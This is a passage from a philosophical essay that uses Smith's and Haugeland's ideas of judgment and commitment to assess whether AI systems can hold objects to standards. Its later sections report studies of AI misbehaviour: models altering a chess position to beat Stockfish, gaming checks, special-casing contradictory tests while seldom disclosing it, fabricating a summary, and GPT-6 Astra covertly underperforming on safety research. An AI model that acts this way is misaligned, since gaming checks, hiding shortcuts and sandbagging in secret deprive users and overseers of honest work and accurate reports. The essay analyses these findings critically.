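| Somebody altered the agent's record of the hash | No | Yes |

To tell the corrected file from the replaced one, the agent needs a standard for how a file can change and still be the same file. Haugeland would call this a constitutive standard. Smith's condition therefore depends on Haugeland's, since nobody can keep track of a particular thing without some grasp of what would make it a different one.

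An exact copy usually does no harm, because people seldom care which of two identical files they have. But if a stranger takes one of two identical USB sticks, they may care a great deal which one is left.

The altered record tests whether the agent defers to the world. The agent's record is a representation too, and here it is wrong. An agent that always trusted its record would reject the genuine file, but one that deferred to the world would suspect both the file and the record and look for independent evidence, such as the backup.

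A harder test would swap the user's stick for a perfect duplicate. The agent's checks all pass, it copies the file to the duplicate, and a reliable witness then reports the swap. People would have been fooled too, so the copying alone doesn't count as a failure. The agent should be judged on how it responds to the report. A language model may well say that the file went to the wrong stick, but it would be better evidence if the agent tried to get the original back and delete the file from the duplicate. It would then be treating the user's stick as something more than whatever passes its checks.

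In an interview with Brocklehurst (2018), *Brian Cantwell Smith on what alarms him*, Smith worried about how people would tell what AI systems are authentically capable of from what they can "superficially mimic or simulate". Varying the test cases helps guard against mistaking an imitation for the real ability, because an agent that had only learned to stop at a mismatched hash would fail several of them.

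An agent that passed all these tests would meet much of Smith's condition. It would distinguish an object from its description, allow for misleading appearances and let other evidence overrule its own records. But it would have done less of the registration itself, because the operating system had already divided the data into named files.

Smith also required that the difference between right and wrong matter to the system, and that it take itself to be a knower. The agent meets a small part of the second requirement, because its notes on what it read, and when, allow it to doubt its own earlier reading. But nothing in the example shows that the outcome matters to the agent as well as to the laboratory.

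### Reckoning and judgment

Smith calls what computers already do well "reckoning". A system reckons when it processes representations without understanding what they are about, even if the results are useful to people who do understand. He uses "judgment" for the understanding that involves taking objects to be objects, distinguishing appearance from reality and deferring to the world.

Smith also gave judgment a broader meaning. The University of Copenhagen's abstract for his talk *Reckoning and Judgment* defines it as dispassionate, deliberative thought that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. In the book, he compared it to *phronesis*, the Greek term for practical wisdom, and said it involves prudence and even virtue.

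The trickster in Smith's own example shows that one of these abilities can exist without the other. To play the trick, the trickster has to know that the two sticks are different objects and that the computer will treat them alike. This requires all the understanding the computer lacked, but it doesn't require virtue. Smith could reply that reason already includes commitment, since he rejected the idea that caring belongs only to the emotions. But the trickster can be committed to keeping track of the right stick without being committed to justice. Whether a system's states are about their objects seems to depend on the first commitment, so lacking the second should not disqualify a system.

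The reviewer at Drossbucket complained instead that it was hard to tell when Smith was sketching a detailed mechanism and when he was leaving space for a future theory. Toribio had raised a related problem with the 1996 book. Smith wanted to explain how subjects and objects emerge without assuming either, but he began with two "regions" that she thought already played those roles.

A condition can be clear even if nobody knows what would produce it. The USB example suggests tests that researchers can run on any system, whatever is inside it. The missing mechanism is a bigger problem for Smith's prediction that neither deep learning nor any successor then on offer would lead to genuine intelligence, because without an account of what gives rise to judgment, it is hard to show that training can't produce it.

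The prediction concerned particular approaches to AI. According to Schrier's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (2021), Smith was sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and said several times that his arguments did not rule out genuinely intelligent AI in principle.

Hauser's review *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* questions the contrast with people. Racism and sexism appeared in people long before they appeared in algorithms, and Hauser asks what Smith makes of human failures of judgment. He also argues that AI systems now create parts of social reality, such as credit scores, so deferring to the world increasingly means deferring to their output. A credit rating, like a greeting, is partly whatever people accept it to be, so if lenders turn someone down because of a low score, that person does have poor credit. But a score is also supposed to predict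 whether the borrower will repay a loan, and repaying can show that the prediction was wrong.

### Smith's account after language models

Smith published the book before chatbots based on language models became widespread. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher and his friend for thirty years, reassessed it after his death. Smith had written that no approach to AI had begun to deal with what developing judgment would involve, and Mitchell says in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that this is still true. She attributes AI's medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation to reckoning. In her view, language models did not have to work out how to divide the world into objects, because they received that division "on a silver platter" in human text.

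People inherit most of their categories too, which weakens that argument. Toribio reports that, on Smith's account, whole language communities can share the responsibility for registering something, and individuals draw on their culture when they do it. So inherited categories can't disqualify a system by themselves. It matters more whether the system can revise them where they fit badly, as doctors do with awkward terminology.

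Schrier wrote in a 2021 review that no existing algorithm would balk at an impossible input. That claim is now outdated, because language models often point out that a request is impossible. This doesn't settle whether they do so for the reasons Smith had in mind.

Mitchell's 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, contains more direct evidence about descriptions and objects. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 with or without the remark about size. In 2025 the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

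A model that kept track of the kiwis should give the same answer, since small kiwis are still kiwis. The drop suggests that the models were responding partly to the wording of the problems. Models have since become far better at mathematics and may no longer make this mistake, and irrelevant details can mislead people too. But the method still suits Smith's question because it changes the description while leaving the objects alone, which is the reverse of what the USB trick does.

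## What commitment requires

The laboratory agent that stopped at a mismatched hash had detected a conflict and acted on it. Smith also required that the difference between right and wrong matter to the system. Haugeland had required much the same thing, which he called "giving a damn". Giving a damn is the core of commitment, the condition he thought no computer could meet.

### The argument

Put as numbered premises, the argument in his 1998 essay and the 2006 interview runs roughly as follows:

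1. A state is about an object only if the object could show that the state is wrong.
2. An object can do this only if standards rule out some combinations of findings about it.
3. Standards rule out a combination only for someone who will not tolerate it, and who therefore repairs the fault or gives up the domain.
4. Refusing to tolerate violations in this way requires caring whether the findings meet the standards, and being ready to give up the whole domain.
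5. Computers cannot care about this or be ready to give up a domain.

Haugeland concluded that computers have no states that are about objects in the full sense, apart from the aboutness that people confer on them.

The first premise rests on the idea that a state that cannot fail cannot succeed either. In his interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland contrasted science with astrology. Scientists run experiments that could turn out in many ways, and their laws are compatible with only some of the outcomes, so their own results can contradict those laws. An astrologer who predicts a month of change and opportunity rules out almost nothing. The second premise depends on Haugeland's claim that no two findings conflict by themselves, as with the walker's deer and cow.

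Bookkeeping shows why someone has to insist on the standards. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction once as a debit and once as a credit, so the two totals must be equal. Suppose the debits exceed the credits by £540 at the end of the month. One clerk knows that a credit entered on the wrong side produces a difference of twice its amount, so she looks for an entry of £270 and finds it. Another clerk adds an invented credit of £540 and labels it "miscellaneous", which makes the totals match but leaves the error in the books.

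Both clerks know the rule and can see that the totals differ. But only the first clerk can learn from the totals that an entry is wrong, because the second will accept any entries and invent whatever makes up the difference. The second clerk lacks "a resolve not to stand for it", a phrase of Haugeland's that *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes.

The claim that this resolve requires caring is less secure. The first clerk may search because she wants the books to be right, or because her employer dismisses clerks who invent entries. If she only fears dismissal, she might well invent an entry when she is sure that nobody will check. Haugeland said that someone who didn't give a damn about conflicts between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist. The clerk's example suggests why, since caring about the books keeps people searching when no outside pressure does. This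 is good evidence about people, but it doesn't show that only caring could have this effect.

Only the last premise mentions computers, and its truth depends on what caring involves. If caring about the books is just a settled tendency to hunt for the missing £270, a machine could care. If it requires a living body or a sense of who one is, far fewer people would say a machine could care. The case against machines therefore depends mostly on premise 4, where Haugeland moves from refusing to tolerate a violation to caring about it.

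### Ordinary and authentic responsibility

Haugeland distinguished two kinds of responsibility, and the argument depends on both. Scientists exercise ordinary responsibility when they try to bring theory and observation into agreement. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described most research as solving such problems within an accepted framework. This usually succeeds, but sometimes it fails even after great effort, and Kuhn called the result a crisis. Scientists then need what Haugeland, borrowing from Martin Heidegger, called authentic responsibility, which means facing the possibility that they may have to give up the framework itself.

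Eighteenth-century chemistry went through such a crisis. Chemists thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but careful weighing showed that metals get heavier when they burn. Ordinary responsibility meant checking the scales and looking for something that could account for the extra weight. A few chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Antoine Lavoisier proposed that burning metals take up oxygen and that there is no phlogiston. Richard Kirwan published a defence of phlogiston in 1787 and gave it up in 1791. Joseph Priestley, who had prepared oxygen, was still defending phlogiston in 1800.

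Haugeland requires the second kind of responsibility for the same reason he gives for the first premise, applied to the framework as a whole. Someone who will never give up phlogiston can always adjust something else, for example by giving it negative weight, and then no laboratory result can count against it. Haugeland wrote of the objects in a domain that "by not cooperating, they have the power to bring it down", but they can do so only if people are willing to give the domain up.

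But giving up at the first anomaly would be no better, and scientists have no rule for when to stop defending a framework. Priestley seems to have cared about the evidence as much as Kirwan did, so holding on too long, or giving up too soon, would not show that a machine didn't care about the evidence.

Haugeland also qualified the requirement, saying that authentic responsibility is needed "at least sometimes and in some people". Most people never come close to overthrowing a theory of combustion, and he did not deny that they can have beliefs about metals. If only some members of a community need to be capable of authentic responsibility, a trained system that could count as a member might need only ordinary responsibility.

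### Refusing a rule

Haugeland supported his claim about computers by considering what it is to follow a rule. In one sense every physical object follows rules, as the moon does when it keeps going round the earth in the same way. He was interested in systems that take a rule in some language or code and then reliably act on it. Computers do this, and people do too, up to a point. But he thought only people can refuse the rule, since a computer must run whatever program has top priority.

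He anticipated the reply that someone who refuses out of love, faith or conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule, much as a secure operating system blocks a program. He called this "absurd, and even vile". In his view, distinguishing what one ought to do from what one is told to do is a matter of "standing up and deciding who one is". This explains what he thought the reply left out, but it gives no independent reason to think that a computer couldn't do the same.

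The argument has some force against hand-written programs. Such a chess program rejects a diagonal rook move because a programmer wrote a rule against it, and would accept the move if someone deleted the rule. A language model's code contains only arithmetic, so the processor can execute it correctly whether the model agrees to a request or declines it.

A defender of Haugeland might say that the trained parameters are now the program, and that the processor will run whatever parameters anyone with access loads. This is true of the processor, but Haugeland explained in the same interview why that should not matter. He was discussing John Searle's Chinese room, in which Searle imagines answering Chinese sentences in Chinese by following English instructions. Searle would produce fluent replies without understanding any Chinese. Haugeland agreed, but called this "quite beside the point", because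 nobody had suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. The hope was that the whole system would. If the processor's lack of understanding doesn't count against the whole system, its inability to refuse a program shouldn't either.

If the argument ruled out every system whose parts cannot refuse, it would also rule out brains, because a neuron can't refuse to fire when its inputs and chemistry make it fire. Haugeland could answer that neurons follow rules only in the way the moon does, while a processor follows instructions that somebody has formulated. That is a real difference between a brain and a hand-written program, but it is much smaller for a trained network. Nobody formulated what the network's parameters make it do, and in this respect they are more like the strengths of connections between neurons.

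People do design the training, however. If developers reward a model for declining certain requests, it may decline them because it was told to earlier. Parents also reward children for refusing things, and some of those children later reject what their parents taught them. A better test of refusal would be whether a system can use its standards to judge its own training and reject something the training favoured. Computation as such doesn't seem to prevent that.

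In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett made higher-order intentionality, the capacity to form beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, a necessary condition of moral responsibility. For example, someone who refuses an order on grounds of conscience may want to obey but also want not to be a person who acts on that desire. Dennett saw little sign of this capacity in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

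Haugeland could not simply adopt this account. Dennett's condition applies to something that already has beliefs and desires, whereas Haugeland thought nothing has genuine beliefs unless it can take responsibility. If commitment consisted of beliefs about beliefs, it would presuppose what he wanted it to explain. He had to describe commitment in some other way, and his writings allow at least three readings of it.

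### Commitment as a disposition to repair

On a functional reading, commitment is a stable disposition. When a committed system detects a violation of a standard, it looks for the source. It keeps the standard through isolated failures, passes up easy ways of making the violation disappear, and gives up or replaces the standard once repair has failed for long enough.

Ordinary accounting software doesn't have this disposition. Many packages block every violation by refusing to save an entry whose debits and credits differ, but they don't look for the incorrectly entered invoice, and they couldn't conclude that double-entry bookkeeping was the wrong system for the business. A network tuned to the statistics of its environment, as in Colombo's proposal, need not have the disposition either. Still, the description doesn't mention life or selfhood, and on this reading Haugeland's claim that computers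 cannot be committed is an empirical claim that could be true of one system and false of another.

An obvious complaint is that such a system would only imitate commitment. In his 1985 book on AI, Haugeland predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared what he called their "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects that Haugeland had not shown that a system must simulate the processes behind ego involvement to understand it, and that even if it must, it could simulate ego involvement without having any.

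The second objection was meant to help machines, but it concedes that simulated commitment differs from real commitment, which is the basis of the complaint. How much the difference matters depends on what the simulation is for. Searle remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill produces a real total. In the first three premises, the role of commitment is to get somebody to withdraw findings that conflict with the others, and a simulated clerk who traces the £540 to a misplaced £270 has found the misplaced entry. Simulated commitment would therefore count as commitment for the purposes of those premises.

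Haugeland's best reason for requiring more than the disposition is that something has to keep it in place. Suppose developers train a system on bookkeeping and reward it whenever the totals agree. An invented entry earns the same reward as a real correction and takes less work, so training will tend to produce the second clerk. Developers can add checks for invented entries, but the system may then learn to avoid only the ones the checks catch. A system that had something to lose if the books were wrong would have a reason to get them right even where the checks would miss an error.

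This makes commitment hard to train, but does not show that it is impossible. It also raises the question of how anything could be bad for a machine itself, rather than for its owners.

### Commitment as a stake in survival

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas tried to explain how anything comes to matter to anything. A stone goes on existing by keeping the material it is made of, but an organism has to keep replacing its material, by eating and breathing for example, and dies if it stops. Because it has to act to keep existing, some things are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone else wants. Jonas contrasted this with a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. He argued that the torpedo serves a purpose but has none of its own, since hitting or missing makes no difference to it.

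Philosophers and biologists in the enactivist tradition, including Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, developed the idea into an account of meaning. In one of their standard examples, a bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar. Sugar is food only in relation to the bacterium's way of keeping itself alive. Ezequiel Di Paolo added in 2005 that self-maintenance alone gives only two conditions, alive and dead. For things to go better or worse for an organism, it also has to register how close it is to the limit of what it can survive and act to stay away from that limit.

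On a biological reading of Haugeland, "giving a damn" begins with an organism's need to keep itself alive. The objection to machines is that a language model has no metabolism and will not die if it is wrong, so nothing is at stake for it and it cannot care about its mistakes.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio accepted much of this diagnosis and proposed changing the machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they argued that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They suggested that an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself, as living things do through homeostasis, which keeps their internal conditions within the range they need to survive. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, feelings signal that something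 needs repair, so a machine would need to sense its own internal state to have anything like them. Man and Damasio thought that the flexible materials used in soft robotics could be the raw materials for such a machine.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a simple version in software by making a neural network's computing machinery vulnerable to the objects it classified. The network used its classifications to turn its internal states up or down, so a mistake could damage its ability to work. They tested it under concept shift, in which the relation between data and labels changes over time, as if a shape that had meant "safe" came to mean "poisonous". The vulnerable network adapted better than one without this design, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. It also did better when the rate of change varied.

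This is evidence that exposing a network to its own mistakes can make it learn more flexibly. It is less clear whether this bears on commitment, because a network can adapt quickly without holding objects to a standard. When a label changes, a committed system should consider whether the world has changed, the label is wrong or its own recognition has failed. A system that quickly accepts every new label will do well only if the changes are real. To test for commitment, researchers could mix real shifts with bursts of false labels and give the network some independent way of telling them apart.

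The network is also less vulnerable than an organism. Its designers decided which internal states would count as damage, and they can restore the network from a saved copy. Deleting the copies would make it more vulnerable, but it is hard to see why this should change what its states are about, since it could do exactly the same things until it failed.

Haugeland's own examples raise a further difficulty for the biological reading. A stake in survival makes some outcomes bad for an organism without giving it any standard for what the objects around it are. The bird that avoids yellow butterflies can die of a bad choice, yet Haugeland still classed its intentionality as ersatz. The same difficulty applies to the bacterium. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Swimming towards them does the bacterium no good, but nothing in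 it treats the chemical as having turned out not to be sugar.

So mortality is not enough for commitment. A threat to life doesn't seem necessary either, since the chemist Kirwan was in no danger whichever theory he chose, and people sometimes die for what they are committed to. An enactivist can reply that human commitments grew out of bodily needs, and that everything known to care is alive. This is a reason to doubt that machines care. But all the known cases come from one history of life on earth, and they don't show which features of living things caring depends on.

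### Commitment as an identity at stake

Lemelin rejects the biological reading on Haugeland's behalf. Death, in the sense Haugeland took from Heidegger, is the collapse of a way of making sense of things and of the sense of self that depends on it. Haugeland asked of a scientist in a crisis, "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" A chemist who had spent a whole career on phlogiston could survive its rejection in good health and no longer know what to do with their life.

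Lemelin starts from a 1979 essay on language, where Haugeland held that nobody can really read without caring about their own identity as an "enduring whole". Lemelin accepts that language models appear to satisfy everything in the essay except this demand for care. One of Haugeland's test sentences was about a raincoat left in a bathtub because "it" was still wet. ChatGPT correctly took "it" to mean the coat, and could explain why.

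He then uses Heidegger to explain why that demand is different. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger held that human existence always involves three dimensions of time. People find themselves in circumstances they did not choose, are absorbed in present routines, and understand themselves in terms of what they might become. Heidegger called this structure care. Lemelin connects each of the essay's other requirements with one of these dimensions. Interpreting chess moves in a consistent way depends on rules fixed in the present, common sense is inherited from the past, and following a detective story means anticipating how things may turn out. For a person, none of these works separately from the others, and all of them involve the question of who the person is.

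This leads Lemelin to distinguish additive from transformative accounts of understanding, terms he adapts from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. On an additive account, people and language models share an ability to process text, and people have something extra, such as a sense of self. On a transformative account, care changes the ability itself, so people and machines have different abilities even when they produce the same sentences. Boyle had similarly argued that reason transforms human perception rather than just adding to the kind of perception other animals have.

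The transformative account conflicts with the common argument that machines may understand text in their own way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Lemelin replies that human and machine "understanding" only look equivalent. A biologist who studies cell division attends to the cells and to what counts as possible in her field, and this matters to her goals, her self-esteem and her life with other people. Taking full responsibility would also mean staying open to the possibility that her field's whole framework needs replacing. In Lemelin's view, language models have no world that could collapse in this way, so there are no objects for them to be right or wrong about.

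If care does transform understanding, a system without care lacks human understanding. Lemelin gives much less support for his separate claim that language models do not care. He points to their indifference to the consequences of what they write, citing a lawsuit in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had led her son to kill himself. But people who care a great deal about some things can be indifferent to the harm they do, so even if the allegation is true, one disastrous conversation can't show whether a system is able to care about anything.

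The requirement of an enduring whole is a more serious obstacle for machines. A language model's parameters serve many conversations at once, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. It isn't obvious whether the parameters, one conversation or the character that the model presents in all of them would have an identity at stake. An agent that keeps records over months and builds on its earlier work is a better candidate, because a failure could undo a project that it has pursued throughout. Even then, someone would have to explain why the failure would be a loss for the agent.

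The existential reading may also be more demanding than Haugeland's argument requires. According to a review of *Dasein Disclosed*, his collected writings on Heidegger, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Haugeland first explained a self in social terms, as a "unit of accountability" that other members of a community hold to shared norms. He later denied that authenticity could be understood socially, and compared a person who takes responsibility for their whole life with a scientist who replaces a failed framework. The reviewer likes much of the comparison but considers it more Haugeland's than Heidegger's. Heidegger had denied that the scientific model of truth applies to the basic priorities of a life.

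If Heidegger was right about this, the comparison fails in an important respect, because weighing could give chemists evidence against phlogiston, but no similar evidence could show a chemist that devoting a life to chemistry was a mistake. To be objective about metals, chemists have to treat the measurements as evidence, and they can do that without their identity depending on the result. A retired chemist who reads about combustion for pleasure could be just as willing to give up a theory as someone whose identity depends on chemistry, and probably more willing.

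### Whether training could produce the difference

Lemelin aims the contrast at people who expect that adding more parameters, data or modules will produce understanding. But a transformative account describes what an ability is like in something that cares, and leaves open how that thing came to care. Newborn babies do not hold objects to standards. They come to do so over several years of growth, practice and correction, without anyone inserting an extra part at the end. If the account is right, their perception and speech change in kind along the way, even though the causes are gradual.

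Training can also reorganise an ability instead of adding to it. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks first memorised the training examples and did little better than chance on new ones, but after much longer training they became almost perfect on the new ones too. Later work on a network of this kind found that it had developed a general method and then lost most of what it had memorised. The example shows that small adjustments to parameters can replace one ability with another that gives the same answers on the original examples, although the network did not come to care about arithmetic.

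Haugeland's statements about the limits of machines varied in strength. In 1979 he wrote that machines "(at present) lack any personality", and concluded from this that nothing could matter to them. By 2006 he was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of taking responsibility. In the interview, he supported this mainly with the refusal argument, which doesn't apply to trained systems.

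Lemelin could accept that training might produce care and still deny that anyone could tell from a system's output whether it cares. He sees no sign of principled limits on what language models can be made to do, and he thinks equivalent behaviour would not make their abilities equivalent to ours. But if no behaviour could count for or against care, it is hard to say why anyone should accept his claim that current models lack it.

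Haugeland described commitment largely through what committed people do. They look for the fault, don't fudge the result, and eventually give up a domain that cannot be made to work. If training had made a system committed, it should therefore behave differently from one that had merely learned to satisfy its checks. The difference would most likely appear where inventing an entry is easy, earns the same reward as finding the real error, and nobody will look.

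## Whether trained systems behave as if committed

On the functional reading, commitment is a disposition to repair violations instead of hiding them. Nobody can observe a disposition directly, but it should show in behaviour. A committed system would:

1. hold to a standard under pressure, and change an answer only for reasons that bear on the object;
2. decline to win by breaking the standard;
3. report that a task is impossible when nothing that meets the standard would complete it.

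Researchers have looked for all three in language models, though not to test Haugeland's account. Most were studying reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which a system scores well by means its developers or users did not intend.

### Answers under challenge

A reasoner should revise an answer when given relevant new evidence, but should not abandon a correct one merely because someone seems doubtful. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, examined how well language models weigh such challenges. A model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. It was then told what another language model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50% (chance) to 100%. This other model was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree,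 disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether the first model could see its original answer.

The main model tested was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, these rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%.

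An ideal reasoner would combine its confidence in its first answer, c, with the adviser's accuracy, a. If the adviser disagrees, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

With c = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this comes to about 0.63, so the reasoner should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagreed with it, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.96. An adviser that is right half the time provides no information, yet Gemma usually switched when such an adviser disagreed and its own confidence was below 0.77. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement changed it by about the right amount.

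Gemma therefore changed its answer too readily when criticized, but also kept an answer too often when it could see it. The second bias disappeared when the researchers said that the displayed answer came from a different model. Gemma was not just copying what it saw. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, and it then abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time. But whether it kept an answer about a city's latitude depended partly on whether that answer was presented as its own, which is irrelevant to where the city is.

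People also favour their own earlier choices, and Gemma 3 is well behind current models. A more basic limit on what the study can show about commitment is that a latitude is a finding rather than a standard. Giving up a finding can be a way to keep a standard, as when the walker took back the report of a deer. A more direct test would press a model to accept something that the standards exclude, such as the claim that Ban Pa Sak lies at both latitudes. The results bear mainly on resilience, since several findings can hardly combine to overturn a mistaken one if the model gives a single contrary opinion two and a half times the weight it should.

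Pressure can also come without any evidence. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, asked seven models to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. A sentence about being under pressure made the models discount later rewards 2.8 times as steeply in a new conversation, but 12.6 times as steeply when it followed a first round of answers. This result is a good reason not to infer a stable character from one set of answers, although impatience does not violate a standard.

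### Changing the game instead of playing it

In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Some of the models altered the game instead of losing it. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did so in a substantial fraction of trials without being prompted to. Older models such as GPT-4o tried it only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

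Human players cheat too, often by secretly consulting a program like Stockfish. That breaks a regulation on what players may do, but the pieces still move legally. Altering the position breaks the standards that define chess, so the result is not a win at chess. Haugeland thought that a committed player who could not correct a violation would give up the game, whereas the models in effect gave up chess while still trying to win it.

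A model could have taken its task to be getting the software to record a win, though. Playing chess would then be only one way to do that, and the model may not have been trying to play at all. In that case, its conduct would show no commitment to chess, but would provide little evidence about whether it could commit itself to anything else.

The same behaviour occurs outside chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, five of which involved no programming. In one, the model acted as a salesperson who could reach a quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another, it had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work,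 saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article it had never seen, much as the clerk invented a credit of £540.

Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least occasionally in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reasoning training, mostly with reinforcement learning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Reasoning training relies heavily on automatic checks of mathematics and code, so these results support the worry that rewarding a system for passing checks will produce the dishonest clerk. They also suggest that the gaming spreads to tasks the checks never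 covered.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the specification, which describes what the program should do. A model might have to write a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model should stop and point out the conflict. It can pass only by violating the specification, for example by adding a special case for 7, so researchers can count violations without guessing at the model's motives.

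The researchers told the models exactly that, and also told them not to change the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects when one test was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong test. The results depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose instruction and 1% under the strict one, while the strict instruction reduced o3's rate only to 33%.

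Another change let the model end a task by flagging it for a person. On the software projects with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 evidently detected that many of these tasks were faulty, but was less likely to stop without an explicit option to do so. Employees also report more problems when they have a formal way to do so, but a committed clerk would report that the books don't balance even without one.

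Cheating rates for 2026 models vary widely. On the benchmark's short problems, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 simpler tasks on the same principle. One asked for a function that recognises palindromes whatever their punctuation, while a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Five models each attempted every task six times, under varying pressure and with or without a warning that a person would review the changes. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, the Qwen model in 69% and the DeepSeek model in 65%.

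When they cheated, GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict in their written reasoning 95% of the time, but they clearly disclosed it to the user only 27% of the time. Neither the pressure nor the warning about a reviewer had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests did have an effect. Ozer and Nti ran 280 more attempts with that sentence, including attempts by two further models that had previously cheated in 69% and 100% of theirs, and found no cheating.

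This makes it less clear that the earlier behaviour was cheating. The original instructions told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. A programmer might reasonably take the tests as the final word on what the client wanted. On that view, the models were holding to a standard, though not the one the researchers had in mind. The low rate of disclosure weakens this defence, because someone who honestly thought the tests took priority would have every reason to mention that they contradicted the specification.

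Clear instructions do not always prevent cheating, either. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, with internet access but an explicit rule against cheating. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged 20–36% of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code. These figures are rough, because the judges disagreed with each other on 40–57% of the tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a similar problem at METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task an AI system can complete. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose about tenfold, to more than 270 hours, if it counted the model's cheating as success. METR concluded that none of its figures was a robust measure of what the model could do.

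It seems hard to train a system to be both persistent and honest in its reports. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI cancelled the model's release because it had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and explaining what it had done. OpenAI's assessment of the later GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found them more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A system that persists only in finishing will treat a standard as another obstacle, whereas Haugeland's committed scientist keeps looking for a result that meets the standards.

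### Doing less without refusing

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task was presented as safety research, and about 16% when a matched task was presented as capabilities research. The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model often did not tell the user that it was doing less.

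Haugeland thought that a person can refuse to follow a rule and a computer cannot. If Astra held back because it thought the work was wrong, it departed from its instructions for a reason of its own, which is much of what he said no machine could do. But most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded the runs in which Astra had explicitly refused or decided to withhold help, so refusal may not be the main cause. Doubt may have made its work worse without any decision to hold back, as sometimes happens with people who are uneasy about a job.

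Even if the behaviour was refusal, training may have favoured it. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that, in certain tests, one of its automatic graders rated covert withholding above both open refusal and full completion, though it couldn't establish that this caused the increase. A system that does what its grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes, has not yet used its standards to judge its own training.

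The concealment counts more clearly against commitment. Astra openly refused 1.63% of safety requests, so concealment was not its only way of declining. When an employee refuses openly, a manager can answer the objection or accept it, and either of them may turn out to be mistaken. An employee who secretly works badly prevents this exchange. One researcher's project stalled for days with Astra, then moved quickly with another model. Haugeland described refusal as standing up and deciding who one is, and working badly in secret avoids standing up. The episode therefore weakens the claim that a machine can only do as it is told, but Astra showed little of the responsibility that Haugeland thought refusal expressed.

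### What failures and successes prove

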